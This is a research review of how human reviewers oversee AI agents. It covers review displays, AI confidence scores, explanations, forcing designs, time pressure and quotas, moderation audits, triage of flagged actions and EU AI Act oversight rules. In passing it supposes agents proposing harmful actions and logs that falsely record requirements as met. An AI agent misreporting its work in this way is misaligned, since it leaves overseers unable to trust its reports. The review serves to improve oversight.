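Longer accounts of an agent's steps can have the opposite effect on AI reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that they made some AI models reject more correct work.

### A clearer display that raised confidence in wrong answers

The list of requirements had done best, so the researchers added it to the standard log and tested the combined display on 12 new people. This display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took the reader to the matching step and screenshot. The comparison display was the standard log alone, which showed every step and screenshot.

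Each person judged eight finished answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and the tasks that went with them. Participants could search the web, had about five minutes per answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 after deciding. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper:

| | Standard log | Linked checklist |
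|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean confidence, all decisions | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Mean confidence, rightly accepted answers | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Mean confidence, wrongly accepted answers | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Mean confidence, wrong answers caught | 3.54 | 4.23 |

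The checklist did not help people catch more wrong answers. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false rejections.

The effect on confidence is more worrying. With the standard log, people were 1.4 points more confident when they rightly accepted an answer than when they wrongly accepted one. An organisation could have used that difference to choose which approvals to recheck. With the checklist, people were 0.1 points less confident when they rightly accepted an answer, so their confidence no longer helped identify mistaken approvals.

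With so few people, all of this is uncertain. The paper gives its effects as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples:

| Effect of the checklist | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, all decisions | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, wrongly accepted answers | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence, rightly accepted answers | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

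The checklist could have made accuracy moderately worse or much better. The interval for the rise in confidence in wrongly accepted answers barely excludes zero, and the estimate rests on 11 decisions with each display. Separation fell by about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. A rough calculation from the reported standard deviations gives a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.9 points for that fall, but it treats every decision as independent when some came from the same person. The result is a good reason to test any new review screen for this problem, but it is too weak to establish that checklists cause it.

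Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect, however, that the checklist's green ticks contributed to the extra confidence, and this is plausible. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own log, so it showed a tick even when the log wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement. Reading that tick was a check that could not have failed, like many of the checks that Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers ran before they submitted faulty code. A tick would be better evidence if it came from a separate program that had compared the requirement with the web page.

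The checklist may still save time. People who caught a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 without it, though the interval for the difference includes zero.

### Confidence scores from the AI

A confidence score can help a reviewer decide which actions to check more closely, though it doesn't show what is wrong with them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how far people follow such scores. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten of the puzzles.

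In eight puzzles the AI's confidence label fitted the outcome, because the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. In seven the label did not fit, because the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. In the remaining five the label was medium. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points when it did not (0 to 4).

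The paper also reports odds that convert into percentages:

| | AI's label fitted the outcome | AI's label did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, wrong after seeing wrong advice | 12% (low confidence) | 32% (high confidence) |
| Wrong at first, still wrong after seeing right advice | 35% (high confidence) | 86% (low confidence) |

People tended to follow advice labeled with a high score and disregard advice labeled with a low one. A low score on correct advice did at least as much harm as a high score on wrong advice, because most people who needed the correct advice ignored it when its score was low.

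Fregosi and colleagues call the two groups of puzzles "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but not in the usual sense. Even a perfectly calibrated AI gets one in ten of its "90% sure" answers wrong, and this experiment would count each of those as miscalibrated. To count as calibrated on every puzzle, an AI would have to recognise all its own errors. The experiment therefore shows the value of confidence that separates an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which calibrating the scores does not provide. The two groups also contained different puzzles, shown in a fixed order, so part of the 18-point difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

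People seem to treat scores as higher than stated at first. Li and Steyvers fitted a model to their participants' judgements and estimated that people initially treated a stated 50% as about 65%.

Good calibration may not be enough, even for a reviewer who takes the scores literally. Earlier experiments had found that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated scores. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue that this happens because a reviewer combines the score with their own impression, and a score that is calibrated on average can be misleading once that impression is taken into account.

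Suppose an AI gives 100 network commands a 40% chance of being harmful and 100 file deletions a 60% chance. Exactly 40 of the commands and 60 of the deletions are harmful, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. The reviewer knows the files well but barely understands the network commands:

| Reviewer's first impression | Network commands (AI says 40%) | File deletions (AI says 60%) |
|---|---|---|
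| Looks fine | 18 of 50 harmful (36%) | 6 of 40 harmful (15%) |
| Looks risky | 22 of 50 harmful (44%) | 54 of 60 harmful (90%) |

If a miss is three times as bad as a false rejection, the reviewer should reject any action with more than a 25% chance of harm. So they should approve the deletions that look fine and reject the network commands that look fine, even though the AI scores the deletions higher. This rule blocks 66 acceptable actions and lets six harmful ones through.

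A reviewer who relies only on their impression and the score, and who treats a higher score as a worse sign, can never arrive at that rule. Their best option is to reject all 200 actions, which blocks 100 acceptable ones. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations where every rule that treats a higher score as a worse sign performs worse than the best rule.

Their remedy is to calibrate the AI's score separately for each level of the reviewer's own confidence. In the example, the AI would display 36%, 44%, 15% or 90% depending on the kind of action and the reviewer's impression, and the reviewer could reject everything above 25%. They call scores that never contradict the reviewer's impression in this way "human-aligned".

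In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people played a card game with an AI's help. They made better decisions when the AI's confidence scores were better aligned with their own confidence, and adjusting the scores to increase this alignment improved both the alignment and the decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment also makes the best decision rule quicker to learn.

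The adjustment would be harder to make in a review queue than in a card game. The software would need the reviewer's estimate before it showed a score, and the organisation would need many past actions with known outcomes at each confidence level. The reviewer's confidence may also drift toward the AI's, as participants' confidence did in the experiment by Li and colleagues, so an adjustment based on last month's estimates could be wrong for this month's.

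### Reasons for one answer, or evidence on both sides

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for relying too much on AI into two kinds. Some, such as confidence scores and explanations, help people understand the AI and how reliable it is. Others make people weigh the evidence for themselves.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), adding explanations to the AI's confidence score made little difference to people's accuracy. About 100 people in each group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted.

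The pattern was the same for book reviews and for questions from the US law school admission test, with no significant gain from explanations. On the reviews, explanations written by a human expert did no better than the AI's own, so the lack of gain was probably not due to poor explanations.

Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but the overall average hid these opposite effects. A highlighted phrase is an argument for one side, and people became more willing to agree with that side whether the AI was right or wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier work that found the same problem with longer texts, where people tended to believe plausible explanations without examining their logic.

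Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the AI's second choice, in one version only when the AI's confidence was low. In that version, people agreed with the AI less often when it was more likely to be wrong, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Rejecting doubtful advice helps only if the person can then find the right answer. Reviewing an agent's action is easier in this respect, because the reviewer can stop a bad action without knowing what the agent should have done.

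*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found a display that avoids the trade-off, at least for a while. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human judgments for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

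They then tested ten ways of helping the raters with the 280 cases. Showing raters the AI's verdict, confidence or reasoning led them to rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that raters with this evidence got about 85% of the 280 cases right.

Many review queues resemble that set of 280 because an automatic check has already passed the easy cases. The AI's verdict is least reliable on the harder cases that remain, so it is a poor thing to show the reviewer.

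As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that included the AI's opinion made them less accurate. An organisation's test results from new reviewers may therefore not hold for its experienced ones.

### Making people decide first

Designers can also try to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing functions*. One showed the AI's suggestion only after the person had given their own answer, another showed it after a 30-second wait, and the third showed it only if the person clicked to see it.

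The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. These are the shares who picked out the right ingredient:

| | No AI | AI with plain explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

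The forcing designs more than tripled how often people were right when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those meals. Over all meals, the forcing designs made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right on about 72% of meals with plain explanations and about 67% with a forcing design, so people using the forcing designs seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad. That tradeoff is worthwhile when a miss does more harm than a false rejection.

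The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. Everyone in the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues also decided first, and confident wrong advice still changed the minds of many who had been right. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies have found that forcing functions made people follow an AI's advice less critically.

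Participants' opinions of the designs were a poor guide to how well the designs worked. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse on the meals where the AI was wrong. An organisation that chose a review screen by asking reviewers which one they preferred could therefore pick one that lets more errors through. But preferences still matter, because reviewers can turn off prompts they find tiresome, as many users of Claude Code have done, and a forcing design can't prevent errors once it is off.

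It is also unclear what "deciding first" would mean for someone approving an agent's command. The command is the suggestion, so the reviewer would have to say what the agent should do next before seeing what it proposes. That might be practical before a large deletion or a payment, but not hundreds of times a day. A less demanding version would show the command immediately but withhold the agent's rationale until the reviewer had made a provisional choice.

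### When checking is worth the effort

Explanations help in some experiments and not in others. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this is because people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of trusting the AI. On this view, an explanation reduces errors only if it makes checking much easier.

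In one study, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. Small mazes were easy enough to solve without it. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether the path crosses a wall takes far less effort than solving a maze of that size.

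Other participants got written directions for the same path ("left, up, right, up"). These contained the same information but took much more work to follow, and people accepted wrong answers as often as they did with no explanation. Another version coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

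The argument can be written as a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile when:

h × s × M > c

Checking an action saves time on average when h × s × M > c, where h is the chance that the action is harmful, s is the chance that the check would expose the harm, M is the time needed to repair a missed harm, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose 2% of actions are harmful, a harmful one takes an hour to repair, and the check exposes 80% of problems. Checking then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 minutes, or about 58 seconds, of repair time per action. A reviewer who needs three minutes to check an action does better to approve it unread, but the check becomes worthwhile if a display reduces it to 20 seconds.

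The rule also shows that making a check easier is not enough. A green tick takes a second to read, but if it only repeats the agent's claim, s is zero and the check is useless. In the maze experiments, s was close to one because the researchers made sure that every wrong path visibly crossed a wall. Nothing guarantees that an agent's written rationale will expose errors in the same way. The experiments measured how often people accepted wrong answers, not how confident they were, so they cannot show whether easier checks improve calibration.

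M is the loss as the reviewer feels it. If a bad approval harms someone else and nobody traces it back to the reviewer, the reviewer has less reason to check than the organisation would like, and a better display will not fully make up for that.

Of the participants in these experiments, professional content moderators are the most like real reviewers. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts, a third of them with no explanation. For another third, they saw the text of the policy rule that the post had supposedly broken. For the rest, they saw tags on the relevant words, such as one marking a phrase as the target and another marking a dehumanising comparison.

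Quoting the rule did not change the moderators' speed, and 92% of them said they ignored it or looked at it only when in doubt. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average. Nine moderators were significantly faster with the tags, 13 were unchanged and three were slower. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

The comparison fits the argument about effort because moderators already knew the quoted rule, while the tags showed them which part of the post they needed to read. Accuracy also did not fall significantly on harmless posts or on posts with wrong explanations. The moderators may have resisted bad explanations better than the participants in other experiments because they could check a tag against the post in seconds.

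The tags came from people, because the best available model produced fully correct ones only about half the time. The result therefore shows what good explanations can do. The researchers measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, which may be less reliable than the moderators' own judgement. They did not ask the moderators how confident they were.

Saving a second per post improves decisions only if moderators can spend the time on harder posts, and a platform that sets quotas may raise the quota instead.

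## How time pressure and quotas affect reviewers

A quota for each shift or a deadline for each item limits how much evidence a reviewer can gather before deciding. Calibration suffers only if the reviewer's confidence doesn't fall along with their accuracy, and experiments have had conflicting results on whether confidence falls.

### Evidence building toward a bound

Psychologists often model a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. A reviewer starts undecided between approving and rejecting. Each thing they notice moves them toward one answer or the other, with some random error, and they decide when the running total reaches a *bound* on either side. A reviewer in a hurry can lower the bound and decide on less evidence.

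In the simplest version, the *drift diffusion model*, the total moves toward the right answer at an average rate v, which is higher for clearer cases. If the bounds lie at a distance B on either side of the starting point and the noise has variance s² per second, then:

share of right decisions = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vB/s²))

mean decision time = (B / v) × (2 × share of right decisions − 1)

Suppose a careful reviewer gets 90% of easy cases right, and evidence on hard cases builds up a quarter as fast. Halving the bound has these effects:

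| | Full bound | Half the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases right | 90% | 75% |
| Hard cases right | 63% | 57% |
| Time per easy case (easy case at full bound = 1) | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Time per hard case | 1.34 | 0.34 |

The reviewer spends less than a third as much time, but their error rate on easy cases rises from 10% to 25%. They are still perfectly calibrated on those cases if they lower their stated confidence to 75%, but they are 15 points overconfident if they keep saying they are 90% sure.

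Confidence must depend on more than how much evidence the reviewer had when choosing. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review, points out that people would otherwise be equally confident in every decision, because they always choose when the evidence reaches the bound. The time taken is another clue, since slow decisions are more often hard ones. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, people judged which way dots were moving, and their more confident decisions were faster and more accurate. Some versions of the model also let the bound fall over time, so a late decision rests on less evidence and deserves less confidence.

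A deadline makes decision time a less useful clue to how hard a case is. In the table, hard cases take 34% longer than easy ones at the full bound but only 9% longer at half the bound. The model therefore predicts that hurried reviewers will be less accurate and less able to tell which cases were hard.

People also keep weighing evidence after they have chosen. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* estimated that its participants settled on their confidence about 0.3 seconds after the choice. Those who took longer were better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2020), in *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation*, controlled how much evidence people saw and found that they stopped using new evidence for the decision once they had enough, but kept using it for their confidence.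 Review software that moves to the next item immediately after the click may leave reviewers less time to settle on their confidence. However, these experiments used simple pictures, and a reviewer may need minutes to understand a flagged action.

### Confidence under speed pressure

Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022), in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, had 32 people judge moving dots, sometimes with instructions to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. When told to be fast, they took 650 milliseconds instead of 832 and got 76.2% right instead of 78.8%. Their mean confidence fell from 4.65 to 4.55 on a six-point scale. These changes are consistent with people gathering less evidence before deciding, but ratings on this scale can't be compared directly with accuracy, so we can't tell whether confidence fell by the right amount.

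Hurrying also made people seem better at recognising their own errors. Their M-ratio, which is meant to measure this ability separately from accuracy, was 0.74 when they were told to be fast and 0.51 when they were told to be accurate. People who answer too early make many mistakes that they notice a moment later, while mistakes caused by unclear evidence are harder to spot. When Desender and colleagues instead estimated how well people used evidence after the choice, they found no difference between the two instructions. M-ratio was also linked to caution in four other datasets, covering 430 people who had not been told to hurry. An organisation that tightened a quota and then saw M-ratio rise could wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become better at recognising their errors.

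Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012) tested calibration more directly in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*. They asked 63 nursing students and 34 experienced nurses to assess 25 simulated patients. For each patient, participants saw five signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, judged whether the patient was at risk of a critical event, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They had 20 seconds for each of the first 12 patients and no time limit for the other 13.

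The time limit made no significant difference to the nurses' overall accuracy or confidence, and their calibration curves were similar with and without it. But it raised their confidence on easy cases, where they were generally underconfident, and lowered it on difficult ones, where they were generally overconfident, so both changes moved confidence toward actual accuracy.

This is weak evidence that time pressure helps. The timed patients always came first and differed from the untimed ones, so practice or the choice of cases could have caused the shifts. Twenty seconds may also have been enough time to read five signs. Yang and colleagues called a case difficult when the patient's outcome contradicted a standard warning score, so a nurse who applied the score correctly would get that case wrong. Part of the overconfidence on difficult cases therefore comes from how those cases were chosen.

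Experience affected confidence more clearly than the time limit did. Experienced nurses and students were both right about 74% of the time, but the nurses' mean confidence was 80 and the students' was 73. On average, the experienced nurses were overconfident by 6.6 points and the students were underconfident by 1.1.

In other experiments, time pressure did lower accuracy. In *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, participants under pressure spent 51 seconds per problem instead of 63, and their success rate fell from 73.8% to 67.9%. Their confidence did not change significantly, though the p-value of 0.056 was close to the usual threshold. If their confidence stayed the same, their overconfidence grew by about six percentage points.

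*Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* compared a ten-minute limit for a whole test of abstract reasoning with unlimited time. Under the limit, accuracy fell by 0.59 standard deviations and confidence by 0.69. These similar falls don't show that calibration stayed the same, because a standard deviation of confidence may not equal a standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* found that confidence was 46% higher under low time pressure than under high.

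One plausible reason for the disagreement is that people lower their confidence when they notice that they didn't have time to finish. Someone who leaves half a puzzle unsolved knows that it is unfinished, but a reviewer who reads a whole command in five seconds may not realise that a longer look would have revealed a problem.

### Deadlines when an AI has already proposed an answer

A person who sees an AI's proposal first can save time by accepting it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their 316 participants spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for fictional aliens by applying written rules to symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine scored 1 and the second-best 0.5. Half the participants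 saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per choice, although they could go over it.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI:** average score | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| **No AI:** seconds per puzzle | 86 | 44 |
| **AI's advice first:** average score | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| **AI's advice first:** seconds per puzzle | 76 | 41 |
| **AI's advice first:** followed wrong or second-best advice | 41% | 59% |
| **Own answer first, then advice:** average score | 0.79 | 0.76 |
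| **Own answer first, then advice:** seconds per puzzle | 79 | 55 |
| **Own answer first, then advice:** followed wrong or second-best advice | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came first, the timer made people follow bad advice much more often, but their average score hardly changed because most of the advice was good. An organisation that monitored only average accuracy could miss this effect.

The people who saw advice first also scored more points per minute with the timer (about 1.1 compared with 0.6), but they lost more per minute too (about 0.4 compared with 0.2). The extra points are worth the extra losses when a mistake means only a missed point, but not when it deletes a customer's files.

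Reviewers may also keep rushing after the time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked with the timer, they behaved much the same without it. An organisation that relaxes a quota might therefore not get careful review back immediately, although nobody has tested this over weeks of real work. Neither experiment recorded participants' confidence.

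More time also helped people reject wrong advice in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020). After training, 47 people saw an AI's prediction of whether each student would pass a course, then made their own. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, choosing cases that participants should have been able to judge. Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time at every time limit.

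The size of this effect is uncertain because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. The researchers also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, when only 58% of the predictions shown to them were right. Participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high, but the main results concern how often they agreed with the AI.

A shorter time limit can also reduce reliance on an AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang, 2023), a study in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to revise it usually reduced reliance. In both studies, people seem to have fallen back on the answer that took the least effort, which was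 the AI's if they saw it first and their own if they had already given one. For someone reviewing an agent, the easiest answer is usually to approve, so if a prompt has a countdown, the software should reject or hold the action when time runs out.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports how confident experts were under time pressure. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred when three-quarters of the time had passed, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

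When the experts worked with the AI, the countdown raised their average reliance on it from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means keeping one's earlier estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. Mean confidence was 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. The experts seem to have relied more on the AI without feeling less confident. But some of the rise may be noise, because the measure counts any change between the two rounds, and hurried estimates are probably less consistent.

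The steady confidence may also have been justified. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 28 experts further in *Stuck on Suggestions*. When the experts used the AI, their average error was 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. When they worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 points to 15.3.

The researchers also counted how often wrong advice changed a correct judgement. A judgement was correct if the estimate fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a genetic test. The experts went from right to wrong after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4), but with so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

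Experts seemed to gain confidence when the AI shared their mistakes. Among estimates that were wrong both times, mean confidence was 3.87 when the AI's figure was close to the expert's earlier one and 3.24 when it was further away. This difference may have arisen because some of the images looked clearer. But a reviewer who treats an AI's agreement as independent confirmation will be overconfident whenever the two tend to make the same errors.

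*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a workplace decision test, measured confidence and accuracy in the same units. Participants were overconfident by 10.9 points in scenarios with time pressure and 14.1 points overall. Overconfidence was highest, at 22.4 points, when the AI gave wrong advice with high confidence. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the lower overconfidence under time pressure doesn't show that time pressure improves calibration.

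### Content moderation: pace, audits and appeals

Content moderators may work under both quotas and audits. In an experiment by Calabrese and colleagues, Snapchat moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average. At that pace, a moderator working eight hours without breaks would judge nearly 1,600 posts. Some posts need only a glance, while others, such as a slur that may be a joke between friends, need much longer. A quota therefore rushes moderators most on the posts they are most likely to get wrong.

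Even if an employer pairs the quota with an accuracy target, such as 95%, and has an auditor recheck a sample, moderators may not read the posts. If only 4% of posts break the rules, a moderator who approves everything, like Reviewer A, will meet any quota and score 96%.

Small audits also penalise careful moderators at random. If an auditor rechecks 50 posts a week, a moderator whose true accuracy is exactly 95% will miss a 95% target in about 46% of weeks by chance. If pay depends on the score, the moderator has a reason to give the answer they expect the auditor to give, even when they think it is wrong. An employer can reduce these problems by auditing removed posts separately from those left up, and by combining several months of results.

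Appealed decisions are not a fair sample, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Appeals do seem to take less work than other ways of finding the right answers. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions and how many of those decisions they reverse.

Suppose moderators remove 10,000 posts, say they are 90% sure each time, and are right about 9,000. Their calibration on removals is perfect. Suppose also that whoever handles the appeals never makes a mistake:

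| | Appealing takes effort | Appealing takes one click |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals appealed | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Right removals appealed | 450 of 9,000 | 2,700 of 9,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 47% | 18% |
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 4% | 6% |
| Apparent overconfidence on appealed removals | 37 points | 8 points |

The true error rate is 10% in both columns, but it cannot be read from any of the figures. A new appeal button cuts the success rate of appeals from 47% to 18%, although the moderators' decisions are the same. An analyst who scored confidence only on appealed removals would call these moderators badly overconfident.

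Posts left up by mistake are even harder to count this way. Under the Act, a person who reported a post can complain if the platform keeps it, but a harmful post that nobody reports never enters the figures. The people who handle appeals may also be rushed. If they confirm most decisions without checking them properly, the reversal rate falls, just as it would if the first decisions had improved. To estimate the error rate, a platform needs to recheck a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed.

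### Two hundred flags in one shift

If a reviewer receives 200 flagged actions in an eight-hour shift and takes no breaks, they have 2.4 minutes for each. If a thorough check takes six minutes, they can check only 80. Checking all 200 would take 20 hours, the work of two and a half reviewers.

The organisation can shorten every review or have the reviewer check fewer actions properly. Let q_short and q_full be the catch rates of a short and a full check, and let r be the share of the harmful actions that are among the 80. If the reviewer approves everything else unread, short checks stop more harm when:

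q_short > r × q_full

If the reviewer picks the 80 at random, r is 80/200, or 0.4. With a full check that catches 80% of harmful actions, short checks are better if they catch more than 32%. Suppose 10 of the 200 actions are harmful:

| Plan | Harmful actions stopped | Acceptable actions blocked unread |
|---|---|---|
| Short check of all 200, catching 50% | 5.0 | 0 |
| Short check of all 200, catching 20% | 2.0 | 0 |
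| Full check of a random 80, approve the rest | 3.2 | 0 |
| Full check of the riskiest 80, which include 8 of the 10, approve the rest | 6.4 | 0 |
| Full check of a random 80, reject the rest | 9.2 | 114 |

*Deciding Fast and Slow* gives a rough idea of how much a short check can achieve, because its shortest and longest time limits, 10 and 25 seconds, differ by the same ratio as 2.4 and six minutes. People caught 48% of the reversed predictions in 10 seconds and 67% in 25. In 1,000 seconds, a reviewer with those catch rates could check 100 cases for 10 seconds each and catch 48% of the errors, or check a random 40 for 25 seconds each and catch about 27% of all the errors. The longer checks would catch more only if those 40 cases contained more than 72% of the errors.

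Short checks did well there partly because people had everything they needed on the screen. To judge an agent's action, the reviewer may have to open a file, run a test or ask the user what they meant. A reviewer who stops after two minutes learns nothing from a test that takes five. For actions like these, short checks could have a catch rate close to zero, and it would be better to check fewer actions in full.

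Checking the riskiest actions helps more than checking a random sample, but only if the actions are ranked well. A classifier that is confident in its mistakes, as Yan's was, can't be relied on to pick the riskiest 80.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* also tested giving more time to doubtful cases. In a second experiment with 479 people, some had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was sure. They were right 61.0% of the time, no better than the 61.5% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case. When participants also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, accuracy was 61.9%, not a significant improvement. But on cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong, the participants who saw its confidence were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI. People who never saw the AI's prediction got 61.8% of those cases right, so extra time,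 even with the AI's confidence shown, made up for only a small part of the harm done by wrong advice.

The organisation also has to decide what happens to the 120 actions that nobody checks. If they wait until the next day, the backlog grows by 120 a day, and after five days one reviewer would need seven and a half shifts to clear the 600 waiting actions. Rejecting them blocks a lot of useful work. Approving them is reasonable only when the harm is small or easy to undo, so the 80 actions that the reviewer checks should include any that could do permanent damage.

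Calibration figures are a poor guide to which plan is working. When 5% of actions are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 95% of the time. If reviewers never reject acceptable actions, an approval is right 97.4% of the time after a short check that catches half the harmful actions, and 99.0% of the time after a full check that catches 80%. A reviewer who says "99% sure" after every short check is overconfident by only 1.6 points, but their approvals are harmful about two and a half times as often as that confidence implies. If the software also records which approvals nobody checked, the organisation can at least tell a considered "99% sure" from a click made to meet the quota.

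## Whether oversight metrics should score calibration

Most records of human oversight describe activity, such as approval rates, override rates, time per review and who signed off what. None of these shows whether a decision was right or how sure the reviewer was. Each also has more than one explanation. For example, override rates can fall because the AI has improved or because reviewers have stopped reading.

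Some guidance goes further. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how they handle personal data. The checklist suggests tracking the error detection rate, which is close to the catch rate, along with how often operators override the system, how quickly they react and how often they disagree with one another. It also suggests inserting simulated anomalies and rechecking a fixed share of logged decisions, such as 10%, although a sample of that size will contain few harmful approvals when harm is rare.

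The checklist recommends displaying the AI's confidence score with its output, but has no item for the operator's confidence. An institution that followed it would record the AI's confidence in every case but not the reviewer's, even though reviewers' confidence tends to move toward the AI's.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration. A coding agent that asks to run tests would usually fall outside this class. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to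 rely too much on AI.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate and does not mention the overseer's confidence in their own decisions. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect six days earlier. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The requirements were delayed partly because the technical standards were late.

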